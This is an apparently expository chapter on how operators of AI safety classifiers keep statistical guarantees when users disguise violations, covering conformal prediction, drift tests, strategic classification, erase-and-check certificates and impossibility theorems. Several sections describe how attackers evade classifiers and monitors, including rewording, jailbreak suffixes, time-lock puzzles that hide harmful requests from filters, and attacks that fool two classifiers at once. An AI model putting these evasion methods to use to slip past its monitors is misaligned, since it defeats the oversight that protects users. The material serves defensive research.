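An operator can use split conformal prediction to set a threshold from the ranks of old violations' scores, but the guarantee assumes that new violations are exchangeable with the old ones. When users reword their requests or disguise them in new ways, that assumption fails and the threshold loses its guarantee. How much protection remains depends on what has changed.

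### A change in prevalence alone

In the mildest case, violations become more or less common, but violations and harmless traffic each look the same as before. A limit on the miss rate still holds, because the operator calibrated it on violations alone and new violations are exchangeable with the old ones. A limit on the false positive rate holds for the same reason. Precision changes, as in the earlier example of a company that closed a ring of fraudulent accounts.

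A limit on the overall error rate, which covers violations and harmless exchanges together, can also fail. With a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier at the company with 1,000 violations among 10 million daily exchanges makes about 5,220 errors a day. That is 0.052% of exchanges, which would meet a limit of 0.06%. If violations rose tenfold, the classifier would make about 7,200 errors a day and break the limit, even with the same recall and false positive rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a correction that weights each calibration example by how much more common its label has become. This correction requires the new prevalence, which the operator can estimate from an audit sample.

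### When the violations themselves change

Enforcement usually changes the mix of violations as well as their prevalence. In the earlier example of weekly bans, open offenders left faster than disguised ones, so the remaining violations were harder to catch.

Let *P* be the distribution of old violations and *Q* the distribution of new ones. The *total variation distance* between them, *d*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If *A* is the set of texts that the classifier doesn't flag, then

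new miss rate = *Q*(*A*) = *P*(*A*) + [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)]

≤ *P*(*A*) + *d* = old miss rate + *d*.

A classifier with a miss rate of 1% could therefore miss up to 31% of violations after a shift of 0.3. The table compares this bound with the actual miss rate in four invented cases. The second case uses the classifier that missed 0.5% of English violations and 5.5% of Indonesian ones.

| Change in the violations | Old miss rate | Distance | Highest rate the bound allows | Actual new miss rate |
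|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many, otherwise the same | 1% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Indonesian share rises from 10% to 50% | 1% | 0.40 | 41% | 3% |
| Four weeks of bans remove mostly open offenders | 20% | 0.48 | 68% | 56% |
| 30% switch to a new wording that always gets through | 1% | 0.30 | 31% | 30.7% |

The bound is far too pessimistic for the change of language, because the new Indonesian users didn't choose their language to avoid the classifier. The bound is almost exact in the last row, where users moved straight to what the classifier misses.

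Stricter calibration helps only with small shifts. An operator can keep the miss rate below 1% after a shift of 0.005 by calibrating for 0.5%. After a shift of 0.3, the operator could guarantee a miss rate below 1% only by flagging everything.

The operator also has to know *d*, and measuring it requires a representative sample of new violations, including those the classifier misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method by Cauchois and colleagues that stays valid for any shift up to a chosen size. The user has no data from which to estimate that size, so they have to assume it.

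Even with labels, the operator couldn't compare texts directly, because long texts almost never repeat and two halves of the same month would seem to have nothing in common. It can compare scores instead, because a flag depends only on the score. The distance between two score distributions is never larger than the distance between the text distributions, and it is much easier to estimate. But the operator still needs the scores of violations it hasn't found.

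### What unlabelled traffic can show

Researchers in domain adaptation study classifiers that people train on one body of data and use on another. Ben-David and colleagues published the field's best-known bound in 2010. Leaving out sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + *D* + λ.

*D* is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on old traffic and how often it disagrees on new traffic. It can't exceed the total variation distance between old and new traffic, and it is often smaller because it isn't affected by changes that no classifier in the family can detect. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new traffic that any single classifier in the family could achieve.

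The operator can measure the old error with its old labels, and can estimate *D* without labels by training a classifier to tell old text from new. But λ depends on the correct labels for new traffic. Suppose a company starts banning satirical speeches in the voice of real politicians, which make up 1% of its traffic. Users keep sending the same requests, so *D* is zero. No classifier can follow both the old rule and the new one, so λ is at least 1%, but the operator can't detect this from unlabelled text.

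This bound is also poorly suited to rare violations, because it covers the error rate on all traffic, which stays low even if a classifier flags nothing. The operator could apply the bound to violations alone, but would then need labels to estimate *D* as well, because it would have to know which new exchanges were violations.

### Reweighting old violations

If an operator knows how the traffic has changed, it can do better than a worst-case bound. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. Let *w*(*x*) be the density ratio, which is how much more common text *x* is now than when the operator calibrated. For a new exchange *x* and a target miss rate α, the operator uses the highest threshold for which

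(weight of old violations below the threshold + *w*(*x*)) / (weight of all old violations + *w*(*x*)) ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 old violations are in English and 100 are in Indonesian, while new violations are evenly split between the two languages. Each old English violation then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Indonesian one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The old threshold missed about ten of the 1,000, roughly half of them in Indonesian. Those ten have a combined weight of about 30 out of 1,000, which is the 3% miss rate in the table. To get back to 1%, the operator lowers the threshold. For a new Indonesian exchange, the lowered threshold can miss at most one of the old Indonesian violations.

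The guarantee now depends heavily on 100 examples. The 1,000 violations have an effective sample size of about 360, by the formula Pinterest uses on its dashboards. Guarantees that hold with high probability for the operator's own calibration set can weaken more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the density ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though that region must contain well under 1% of the old data.

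Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on measurements of aerofoil noise, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting brought the rate back to 90.8%, though the rate varied more from trial to trial. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift.

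An operator has to estimate the weights, but it can do so without new labels by comparing all old traffic with all new traffic. If the policy hasn't changed, a given text is as likely to be a violation as before, so the density ratio for violations is the ratio for all traffic multiplied by a constant. That constant cancels in the formula.

However, the new traffic must not contain anything that was impossible before. If users invent a wording with no counterpart in the old data, its density ratio is infinite and no old example can represent it.

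### Why the weights can collapse

The ratios are hard to estimate from text. Leong found that for three of four safety classifiers, the estimates gave every old example the same minimum weight. Equal weights do not correct for the change in traffic, but they give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so an operator who took a high figure as a good sign would miss the failure.

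The problem arises partly because the representations have more dimensions than there are examples. As a check, Leong randomly split text from a single source into "old" and "new" halves. For one of the three classifiers, the model that estimates the ratios told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on fresh examples.

The table details the gains mentioned earlier from reducing the representations to 32 dimensions. The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the correct label.

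| Classifier | Coverage before | Coverage with 32 dimensions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% | 33 points |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% | 20.5 points |

ShieldGemma's starting figure uses no weighting. Leong's other results imply that the collapsed weights had already reached 76.5%, partly because of a quirk in the formula, so reducing the dimensions added about 13 points. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both classifiers at 128.

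These gains come without a guarantee. Leong measured them on only one kind of shift. He calls it temporal, but he created it by inserting public jailbreak prompts, not sorted by date, into a stream of harmless ones. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the labels changed along with the text, and weighting doesn't correct for that. A prediction set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" also counts as correct, even though it leaves the example unclassified. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so such sets may account for some of the improvement.

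The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had usable weights without any reduction. Weighting raised its coverage by 39 points on paraphrased prompts but by only 2 points on prompts that an algorithm had optimised to fool it.

Using fewer dimensions also makes the method's central assumption harder to meet. The full text of an exchange largely determines whether it violates the policy, but 32 numbers may not. If users find violations that resemble harmless text in those 32 dimensions, a point that used to represent harmless requests now also represents violations, and the weights won't correct for this change.

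### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès avoid density ratios altogether. In their method, *adaptive conformal inference*, the operator keeps changing the error rate it aims for in response to the errors it observes. Applied to violations, the update after the *t*th violation is

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ × (α − *e*(*t*)),

where α is the long-run target, α(*t*) is the miss rate that the operator currently calibrates for, and *e*(*t*) is 1 if the classifier missed the violation and 0 if it caught it. The step size γ controls how quickly the threshold reacts. Each miss lowers α(*t*) and makes the classifier stricter, while each catch relaxes it slightly.

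The proof needs no assumption about where the violations come from. If α(*t*) falls below 0, the classifier flags everything, so it can't miss and α(*t*) rises again. If α(*t*) goes above 1, the classifier flags nothing, so it misses the next violation and α(*t*) falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* violations gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (*T*γ).

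With a target and starting value of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 199/*T*. So after about 19,900 violations, the average miss rate is certain to be at most 2%, even if an adversary chose each violation after seeing how the classifier treated the previous one. The company in the example would see that many violations in about 20 days.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a 90% target. A fixed calibration missed that target for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to it.

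When violations are rare, the adjustments can be very disruptive. With the settings above, three misses in a row push α(*t*) below zero, and the classifier then flags every exchange until about 97 more violations have occurred. At one violation per 10,000 exchanges, it would flag nearly a million exchanges in a little over two hours. A smaller step size prevents such swings but takes longer to meet the guarantee.

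*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. After catching about 20,000 easy violations, the classifier could miss around 200 in a row before it started flagging everything, and its average miss rate would still be 1%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a follow-up method that bounds errors over shorter periods and adapts when the size of the shift changes.

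### What happens when misses have no labels

Adaptive conformal inference requires the operator to learn of every violation, including those the classifier missed. An operator that reviews only flagged exchanges never learns of a miss (the selective labels problem again), so it records *e*(*t*) = 0 every time and α(*t*) only rises. With the settings above, the operator would be calibrating for a miss rate of 6% after 1,000 catches and 51% after 10,000. Using the method with these labels would be worse than leaving the threshold unchanged.

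*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) observes that methods for adversarial data typically assume that the true label arrives at every step. It studies streams in which the label appears only if the prediction set contains it, so a missing label reveals an error. A monitor doesn't get even that signal from an unflagged exchange, because the exchange is almost certainly harmless.

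An operator can get around this by labelling exchanges at random. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must either classify an exchange or ask for its label, and never finds out whether its own classifications were right. Their algorithm asks with a fixed probability of 1/*T*^(1/3), where *T* is the length of the stream. It uses the answers to estimate how well each of |*M*| possible thresholds would have done, and favours the better ones. The expected share of exchanges for which it gives a correct prediction set is at least

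β − (2√(ln |*M*|) + 1) / *T*^(1/3),

where the operator chooses β.

With 10 million exchanges and 32 thresholds, the algorithm needs about 46,000 labels, and coverage falls short of β by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is a good result for common categories, but 2.2% of 10 million is about 219,000 exchanges. Only 1,000 of the 10 million are violations, so a system could miss them all and still meet the guarantee. The 46,000 random labels would include only four or five violations on average.

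Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a task in which a small classifier, trained only on plain prompts, sorts prompts into 13 risk categories and one safe category. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on plain prompts and 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. With β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the algorithm reached 72.1% coverage on the rewrites, using prediction sets that contained three categories on average. A set of three might help a human reviewer, but a blocking system would still need a rule for choosing among them.

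The guarantee also assumes that the adversary fixes the whole stream in advance. The adversary may know the classifier and the algorithm but can't respond to what the system does. Users who reword a request after a refusal break this assumption, though offline monitoring comes closer to meeting it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the stream of exchanges is fixed but adversarial, choosing which ones to label by their content can't improve the guarantee. Concentrating an audit sample on high-scoring exchanges usually helps the operator, but an adversary can put its violations in low-scoring ones.

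### Treating evasion as a game

Another approach is to model how users will respond to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2004, with spam filtering as their main example. Their classifier computes the easiest way for a spammer to alter each message to get past an ordinary filter, then adjusts to catch the altered messages. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues studied *strategic classification*, a game in which the operator commits to a classifier and users respond to it.

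In a simple version, a user with a violating request *x* gains *g* if it gets through and pays *c*(*x*, *x*′) to turn it into *x*′. The user chooses the version that maximises

*g* × [1 if *x*′ gets through, 0 if not] − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Rewording is worthwhile whenever some version that gets through takes less effort than *g*. Suppose it takes an hour to lower a request's score by 0.1 and a fraudster is willing to spend up to two hours. With a threshold of 0.7, violations that originally scored as high as 0.9 can get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches every violation that originally scored above 0.7, even after rewording. But it also flags harmless exchanges that score between 0.5 and 0.7, unless honest users spend time rewording theirs too.

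Hardt and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can find a classifier close to the best possible against users who adapt to evade it, if the effort users need to adapt has a suitably simple mathematical structure. They also proved that without this restriction, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable.

Unlike most of the statistical guarantees, these results cover users who adapt, but they depend on knowing how much effort adapting takes. If someone posts a jailbreak that cuts the work from two hours to one minute, a threshold of 0.5 is no longer low enough. The model can also overestimate how well users evade the classifier, because it assumes they know how the classifier will treat each version, whereas real users have to find out by trial and error.

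### Guarantees against limited edits

*Certified robustness* does not depend on what users want or how much effort they will spend. A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the classifier's verdict on a particular text. For example, some methods compute a bound on the classifier's score that holds however an attacker replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. One calculation can cover all 95 trillion versions of the 20-word request described earlier.

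Kumar and colleagues introduced a simpler method, erase-and-check, in 2023. To protect against an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, the operator runs the classifier on the full text and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. The operator flags the request if the classifier flags any version. One of the 21 versions is the original request, so if the classifier flags the original, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't hide it.

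The classifier's recall on unaltered violations is therefore a guaranteed minimum for its recall under this attack. The guarantee requires 21 runs of the classifier, which could raise a false positive rate of 0.05% per run to about 1%. The number of runs also grows quickly as the permitted edits become more varied. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere, a 100-token text has more than 166,000 versions to check.

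Rewording is outside these limits. Someone can ask for the same phishing email as dialogue in a story, using hardly any words from the original request. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and certificates for suffixes or synonyms would not have covered those attacks. A limit wide enough to cover all rewording would also include harmless texts. A real phishing email and a sample for staff training may differ by only a sentence, so a classifier guaranteed to give the same verdict on texts that similar would have to flag both or neither.

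### Proofs that no filter can catch everything

Several researchers have tried to prove that the remaining gap can't be closed. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start with Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise every harmful program a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

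Their second theorem applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, that the user may know how to undo a transformation that the filter doesn't know, and that a transformed violation is still a violation. If any text is forbidden, some reversible transformation can turn it into any given output, so every output could be a forbidden text in disguise. A filter that must never let a forbidden text through, even in disguise, then has to forbid every output. The filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

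The argument is valid, but it sets a standard that no operator uses, since by the same reasoning a soup recipe could be a coded plan for a bomb. A monitoring classifier estimates how likely a violation is, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that estimate is right. The theorem also concerns a filter that reads only the output, while an exchange classifier can read the user's request for a transformation and treat it as suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the effect of complicated instructions may be impossible to determine without running the model. They also concede that existing models may be unable to carry out every transformation correctly, though tools for running code make this easier.

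*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to derive a result about filters with limited computing power. The result assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computation, even by many computers working in parallel. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's weights, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.

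A language model makes random choices as it writes text. In the proof, an attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt in a similar way but replaces the random choices with a puzzle that contains a harmful request. The target model can reconstruct those choices, solve the puzzle and follow the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the attacker's choices from random ones, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from an innocent one.

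The theorem states that for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is some model for which this attack works. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem does not imply that Claude or Gemini would look for a puzzle hidden in a normal-looking prompt and solve it.

A second theorem applies to output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that it relies on a measure of long-term harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either of them runs. The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent all harm, but less of one for a monitoring classifier, which looks for violations of a written policy. If no reviewer could recognise a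 kind of harm from the text, the company could hardly write a rule against it or label examples of it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety and that whoever oversees a model needs access to its internals. Probes read some of these internals and reuse the model's computation, so they aren't limited to what a fast external filter could compute. The first theorem's assumptions therefore don't cover probes, but this doesn't prove that probes would detect such an attack.

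### Existence and cost

The main reply to these theorems is that an attack can exist and still be impractical. The proofs don't estimate how long a person would need to find a working disguise for a particular model, or how useful the answers would be. Anthropic's red-teaming results and its tests of disguised requests, described earlier, suggest that these obstacles can be substantial. Glukhov and colleagues themselves compare filtering to other unsolvable problems in computer security, which defenders manage with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

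Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing a weakness because it looks artificial. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had considered a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The warning is fair, but one case can't show how often such flaws become practical attacks.

A more serious problem for the reply is that only the first person has to find a disguise, since others can copy it. In the total variation bound, the damage then depends on the share of violations that use the disguise, regardless of whether the first user spent 30 minutes or 30 hours finding it.

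## How can an operator notice that a classifier has stopped working?

When a few people find a way to disguise violations and others copy it, the operator's systems may record nothing unusual. A classifier that misses a violation returns a low score, as it does for a harmless exchange, and doesn't produce an error message as it would if it crashed. Leong points out that accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without any sign of trouble until someone labels new examples, which may take days or weeks.

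A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether it still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). They added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, hardly better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The noise pushed many scores to the wrong side of the boundary without making them less extreme.

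The paper acknowledges that real updates may not resemble random noise. It describes the noise as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula adds noise to each of roughly 900 dimensions, which would produce a rotation of about 30 degrees. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier's confidence can hide a failure than that tiny updates cause failures.

### Comparing new traffic with old

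Without labels, an operator can still test whether its traffic has changed. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* compares the classifier's recent scores with a reference set from a period when it worked well. If *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*, the distance is

*D* = max over *s* of |*F*(recent)(*s*) − *F*(reference)(*s*)|.

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.2. With *n* independent recent exchanges and a much larger reference set, *D* exceeds about 1.36/√*n* by chance only 5% of the time. For 100 exchanges that limit is 0.136, so a *D* of 0.2 would raise an alarm.

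Traffic can change without changing the distribution of scores. *Maximum mean discrepancy* looks for such changes in the embeddings. Let *x* and *x*′ be the embeddings of two old exchanges, and *y* and *y*′ those of two new ones. Then

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

*k*(*a*, *b*) = e^(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2*σ*²).

The function *k* is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones, and *σ* sets how near they have to be to count as similar. If old and new exchanges come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, so they cancel out on average. If the new ones form a separate cluster, the last average is smaller than the others and the discrepancy rises.

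### Checking continuously

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator that runs one independent check a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. The operator could use simulations of long harmless streams to set a higher alarm threshold, but the resulting false-alarm rate would hold only for streams of that length.

Betting tests allow the operator to check after every exchange. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a bettor who buys a statistic at the price of its expected value, and *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses the same idea to compare two streams of data. For a classifier with a normal average score of *μ*₀, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new score *s*ₜ changes it to

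*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ(*s*ₜ − *μ*₀)).

The bettor chooses the stake *λ*ₜ before seeing the score and keeps it small enough that wealth can't fall below zero. The stake is positive if the bettor is betting that scores have risen, and negative if the bet is that they have fallen. If the average is still *μ*₀, no strategy can make a profit on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If *μ*₀ is 0.05, the stake is 2 and every new score is 0.15, wealth grows by 20% per exchange and passes 20 after 17 exchanges.

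Wealth tends to shrink while nothing changes, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the original sum. After months of losses, a bettor needs a long time to recover when a real change occurs. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a method that starts a new bet at every exchange and adds up the winnings. With an alarm level of 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α exchanges. A company that has 10 million exchanges a day and accepts one false alarm a month needs a level of 300 million. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, reaching 300 million takes only about 6.5 times as long as reaching 20.

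The operator has to estimate *μ*₀, which weakens the guarantee. If the estimate is 0.001 too low and the stake is 2, the bettor gains 0.2% per exchange on average even though nothing has changed. In Leong's simulated streams of 500 exchanges, the test raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of streams when it used the true mean and in up to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores. Zhou and colleagues proved that their method controls false alarms as the calibration set grows, and found that 30 calibration examples were enough in their experiments. An operator that wants months between false alarms would presumably need far more examples.

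Zhou and colleagues also note that a narrow measure quickly detects the change its designer expected but may miss others, while a broad measure detects more kinds of change but reacts more slowly. Their bettors therefore update their estimate of what has changed as data arrives. Some use a language model to propose concepts to track, so the operator can also see what is different. On three data sets, one from an AI scribe in a clinic, these monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones. The method's theory assumes independent observations and a single change, but users who evade a classifier may change their requests repeatedly.

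### A test on safety classifiers

Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift: paraphrased prompts, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), long texts, public jailbreaks, and prompts that an algorithm had altered to fool a classifier. Using 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 test cases, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

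The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of cases, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching harmless stream. All 800 shifted streams eventually caused an alarm, so the other 13.2% of cases failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the harmless stream. With windows of 100, the average delay was about 40 exchanges. Some combinations took much longer than others, and the table gives the average delay, in exchanges, for three of the shifts.

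| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Algorithmically altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.7 |

These results provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice a failing classifier. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a classifier that worked perfectly would have given the new prompts high scores and set off the alarm. Shifted prompts also made up all of the traffic after the change. The study is a preprint by a single author, Leong, who says that it measures detection of an artificial change in scores, not of falling accuracy.

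A smaller experiment is closer to what an operator faces when users evade a classifier. Leong took 22 altered prompts that had fooled DeBERTa and added them to a stream of harmless prompts. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the new prompts scored as low as harmless ones. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and a monitor on those scores detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

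Ordinary variety in harmless prompts causes the opposite error, a false alarm. On a mixture of chats, code, creative writing and other harmless prompts, false alarms on DeBERTa's scores rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Leong had already removed prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the rate could be higher on real traffic. Recalibrating on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%, but the operator would have to recalibrate whenever the mixture changed.

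Maximum mean discrepancy detected the shift in all 120 shifted streams on which Leong tried it, as soon as its window was full. But *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that a detectable shift need not make a classifier less safe, and it adds measures of harmful content and model risk to a general test for change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tries to estimate whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct.

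When Leong gave both tests the same reference scores, the betting test was slower, taking 35.7 exchanges on average to detect a failure compared with 27.5 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. The main reason to prefer the betting test is its control of false alarms.

### Why rare attacks escape

Suppose that a share *e* of traffic changes and the rest stays the same. If *G*(*s*) is the share of the changed exchanges that score at or below *s*, then

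*F*(recent)(*s*) − *F*(reference)(*s*) = *e* × [*G*(*s*) − *F*(reference)(*s*)].

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the distance can move by at most *e*, however strange the new exchanges are. For the change to stand out from chance, *e* has to be at least about 1.36/√*n*, which means that

*n* ≥ (1.36 / *e*)².

If one exchange in 10,000 changes, the operator needs about 185 million exchanges to detect the change. A company that handles 10 million a day would wait more than 18 days, and about 18,500 changed exchanges would occur in that time. Its harmless traffic would also have to stay constant to within 0.01% throughout, which is unlikely because a school holiday or a new product can shift it by far more.

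Embeddings don't avoid the problem, because maximum mean discrepancy also shrinks in proportion to *e*. Tests that accumulate small deviations over a long period do better than a short sliding window. In one of Leong's simulations, a window of 100 needed a shift in 20% of traffic, while a running total of deviations could detect a shift in 4% after about 930 exchanges, though 4% is still 400 times as much as one in 10,000.

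### Watching narrow slices

The operator can improve its chances of finding evasive violations by looking only where they are likely to be. A user who rewords a request a little at a time and stops as soon as it gets through will often end up with a score just below the classifier's threshold, and anyone who copies the wording will get a similar score.

Suppose a slice just below the threshold normally holds a share *a* of all traffic. Over *N* exchanges, the change in the slice, measured in standard deviations, is

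*z* = √*N* × (observed share − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.1%, the slice normally contains 3,600 of every 3.6 million exchanges, with a standard deviation of about 60. If one exchange in 10,000 is a new evasive violation and half of these fall in the slice, they add 180 exchanges, so *z* is 3. The company would have enough data in about nine hours instead of 18 days. Harmless traffic in the slice still has to stay steady to within about 5%, which is demanding but far easier than staying within 0.01%.

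An operator who doesn't know how wide to make the slice can use *higher criticism*, which Donoho and Jin (2014) review in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. This statistic is the largest *z* found among the most extreme 0.1% of scores, the most extreme 0.2%, and so on. Searching many slices requires a higher alarm level, but not a much higher one. With 125,000 scores, the level that gives a 5% false-alarm rate is about 3.3 for a version that ignores the few most extreme results, compared with 1.6 for a single slice chosen in advance.

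In one simulation of a million scores, one in every 1,000 was raised by two standard deviations. Higher criticism clearly distinguished this set from one with no raised scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would have moved by only about 0.0007, half of what could occur by chance. However, the simulation assumed independent scores and an exactly known normal distribution, neither of which an operator has.

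Some attacks are too rare and too weak for any test of this kind to detect. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin) calculates a boundary below which even the best test can't reliably tell a changed stream from an unchanged one. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends this to a much wider range of distributions and shows that the boundary depends on how much more common some scores have become. If evasive violations get the same mix of scores as harmless exchanges, no score becomes more common, so that classifier's scores can't reveal the violations however much data the operator collects.

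### Disagreement between classifiers

A second classifier may score those exchanges differently. In Leong's main test, 49 of 100 harmful prompts scored below 0.5 on DeBERTa after an algorithm altered them to fool it. The table shows how many of those 49 a second classifier exposed. A prompt counted as exposed if the second classifier disagreed strongly with DeBERTa or, for the two GPT models, gave it a score of at least 0.5.

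| Second classifier | Evasions exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.5% | about 5%, by design |
| Text-Moderation | 93.9% | about 5%, by design |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 83.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 93.9% | 0.6% |

Random text of the same length caused DeBERTa and Llama Guard to disagree strongly only 12.2% of the time, so their disagreement was not just a reaction to odd-looking prompts. Text-Moderation exposed more evasions than the other local classifier even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa, which suggests that a second classifier need not have a different design.

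Even a 0.6% false positive rate would mean 60,000 false alarms a day among 10 million exchanges. Disagreement between the classifiers is more useful for choosing which exchanges people should label. If one exchange in 10,000 is a violation that evades the main classifier, and GPT-5.1 catches 94% of these, about 1.5% of the disagreements will be real violations, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. At Leong's price of $0.30 per 1,000 short prompts, running GPT-5.1 on a random sample of one million exchanges would cost $300 and find about 94 violations among about 6,100 disagreements. An operator with a cascade would have to send this sample to the second classifier deliberately.

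The method fails when both classifiers make the same mistake. GPT-4o mini exposed only 63.3% of the evasions when Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, and a main classifier trained mostly on English might also be weak in Spanish. The 49 prompts also came from one type of attack on one classifier. A disguise that changes how a reader would understand the text could mislead both classifiers.

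Attackers who know about the second classifier do better against it, and how much better depends on what they have access to. None of 50 altered prompts that fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard. A simulated attacker with the weights of both classifiers fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially scored as unsafe. Another simulated attacker also tried to keep the two scores close together. The defence held against it on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of classifiers but on only 3 of 10 with another.

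These samples are tiny, and each pair was two versions of the same model, so they show that the defence can fail but not how often. A company can keep its own classifiers' weights secret, though anyone can download Llama Guard.

### Monitors that return no score

A monitor can also fail by returning no verdict. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning counts towards its output token limit. Leong had o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 prompts each. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score, because the reasoning used up all the tokens. With a limit of 500, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

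The failure can be worse for harmful prompts, which matter most. Half of o3's replies were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts, and at 117 tokens for altered harmful ones. According to Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 59 tokens gives valid scores for 90% of the harmless prompts but only about 6% of the harmful ones. An operator that tested this limit on ordinary traffic might think it was adequate. The harmful prompts were also longer, so Leong can't say whether the harm, the length or the alterations caused the difference.

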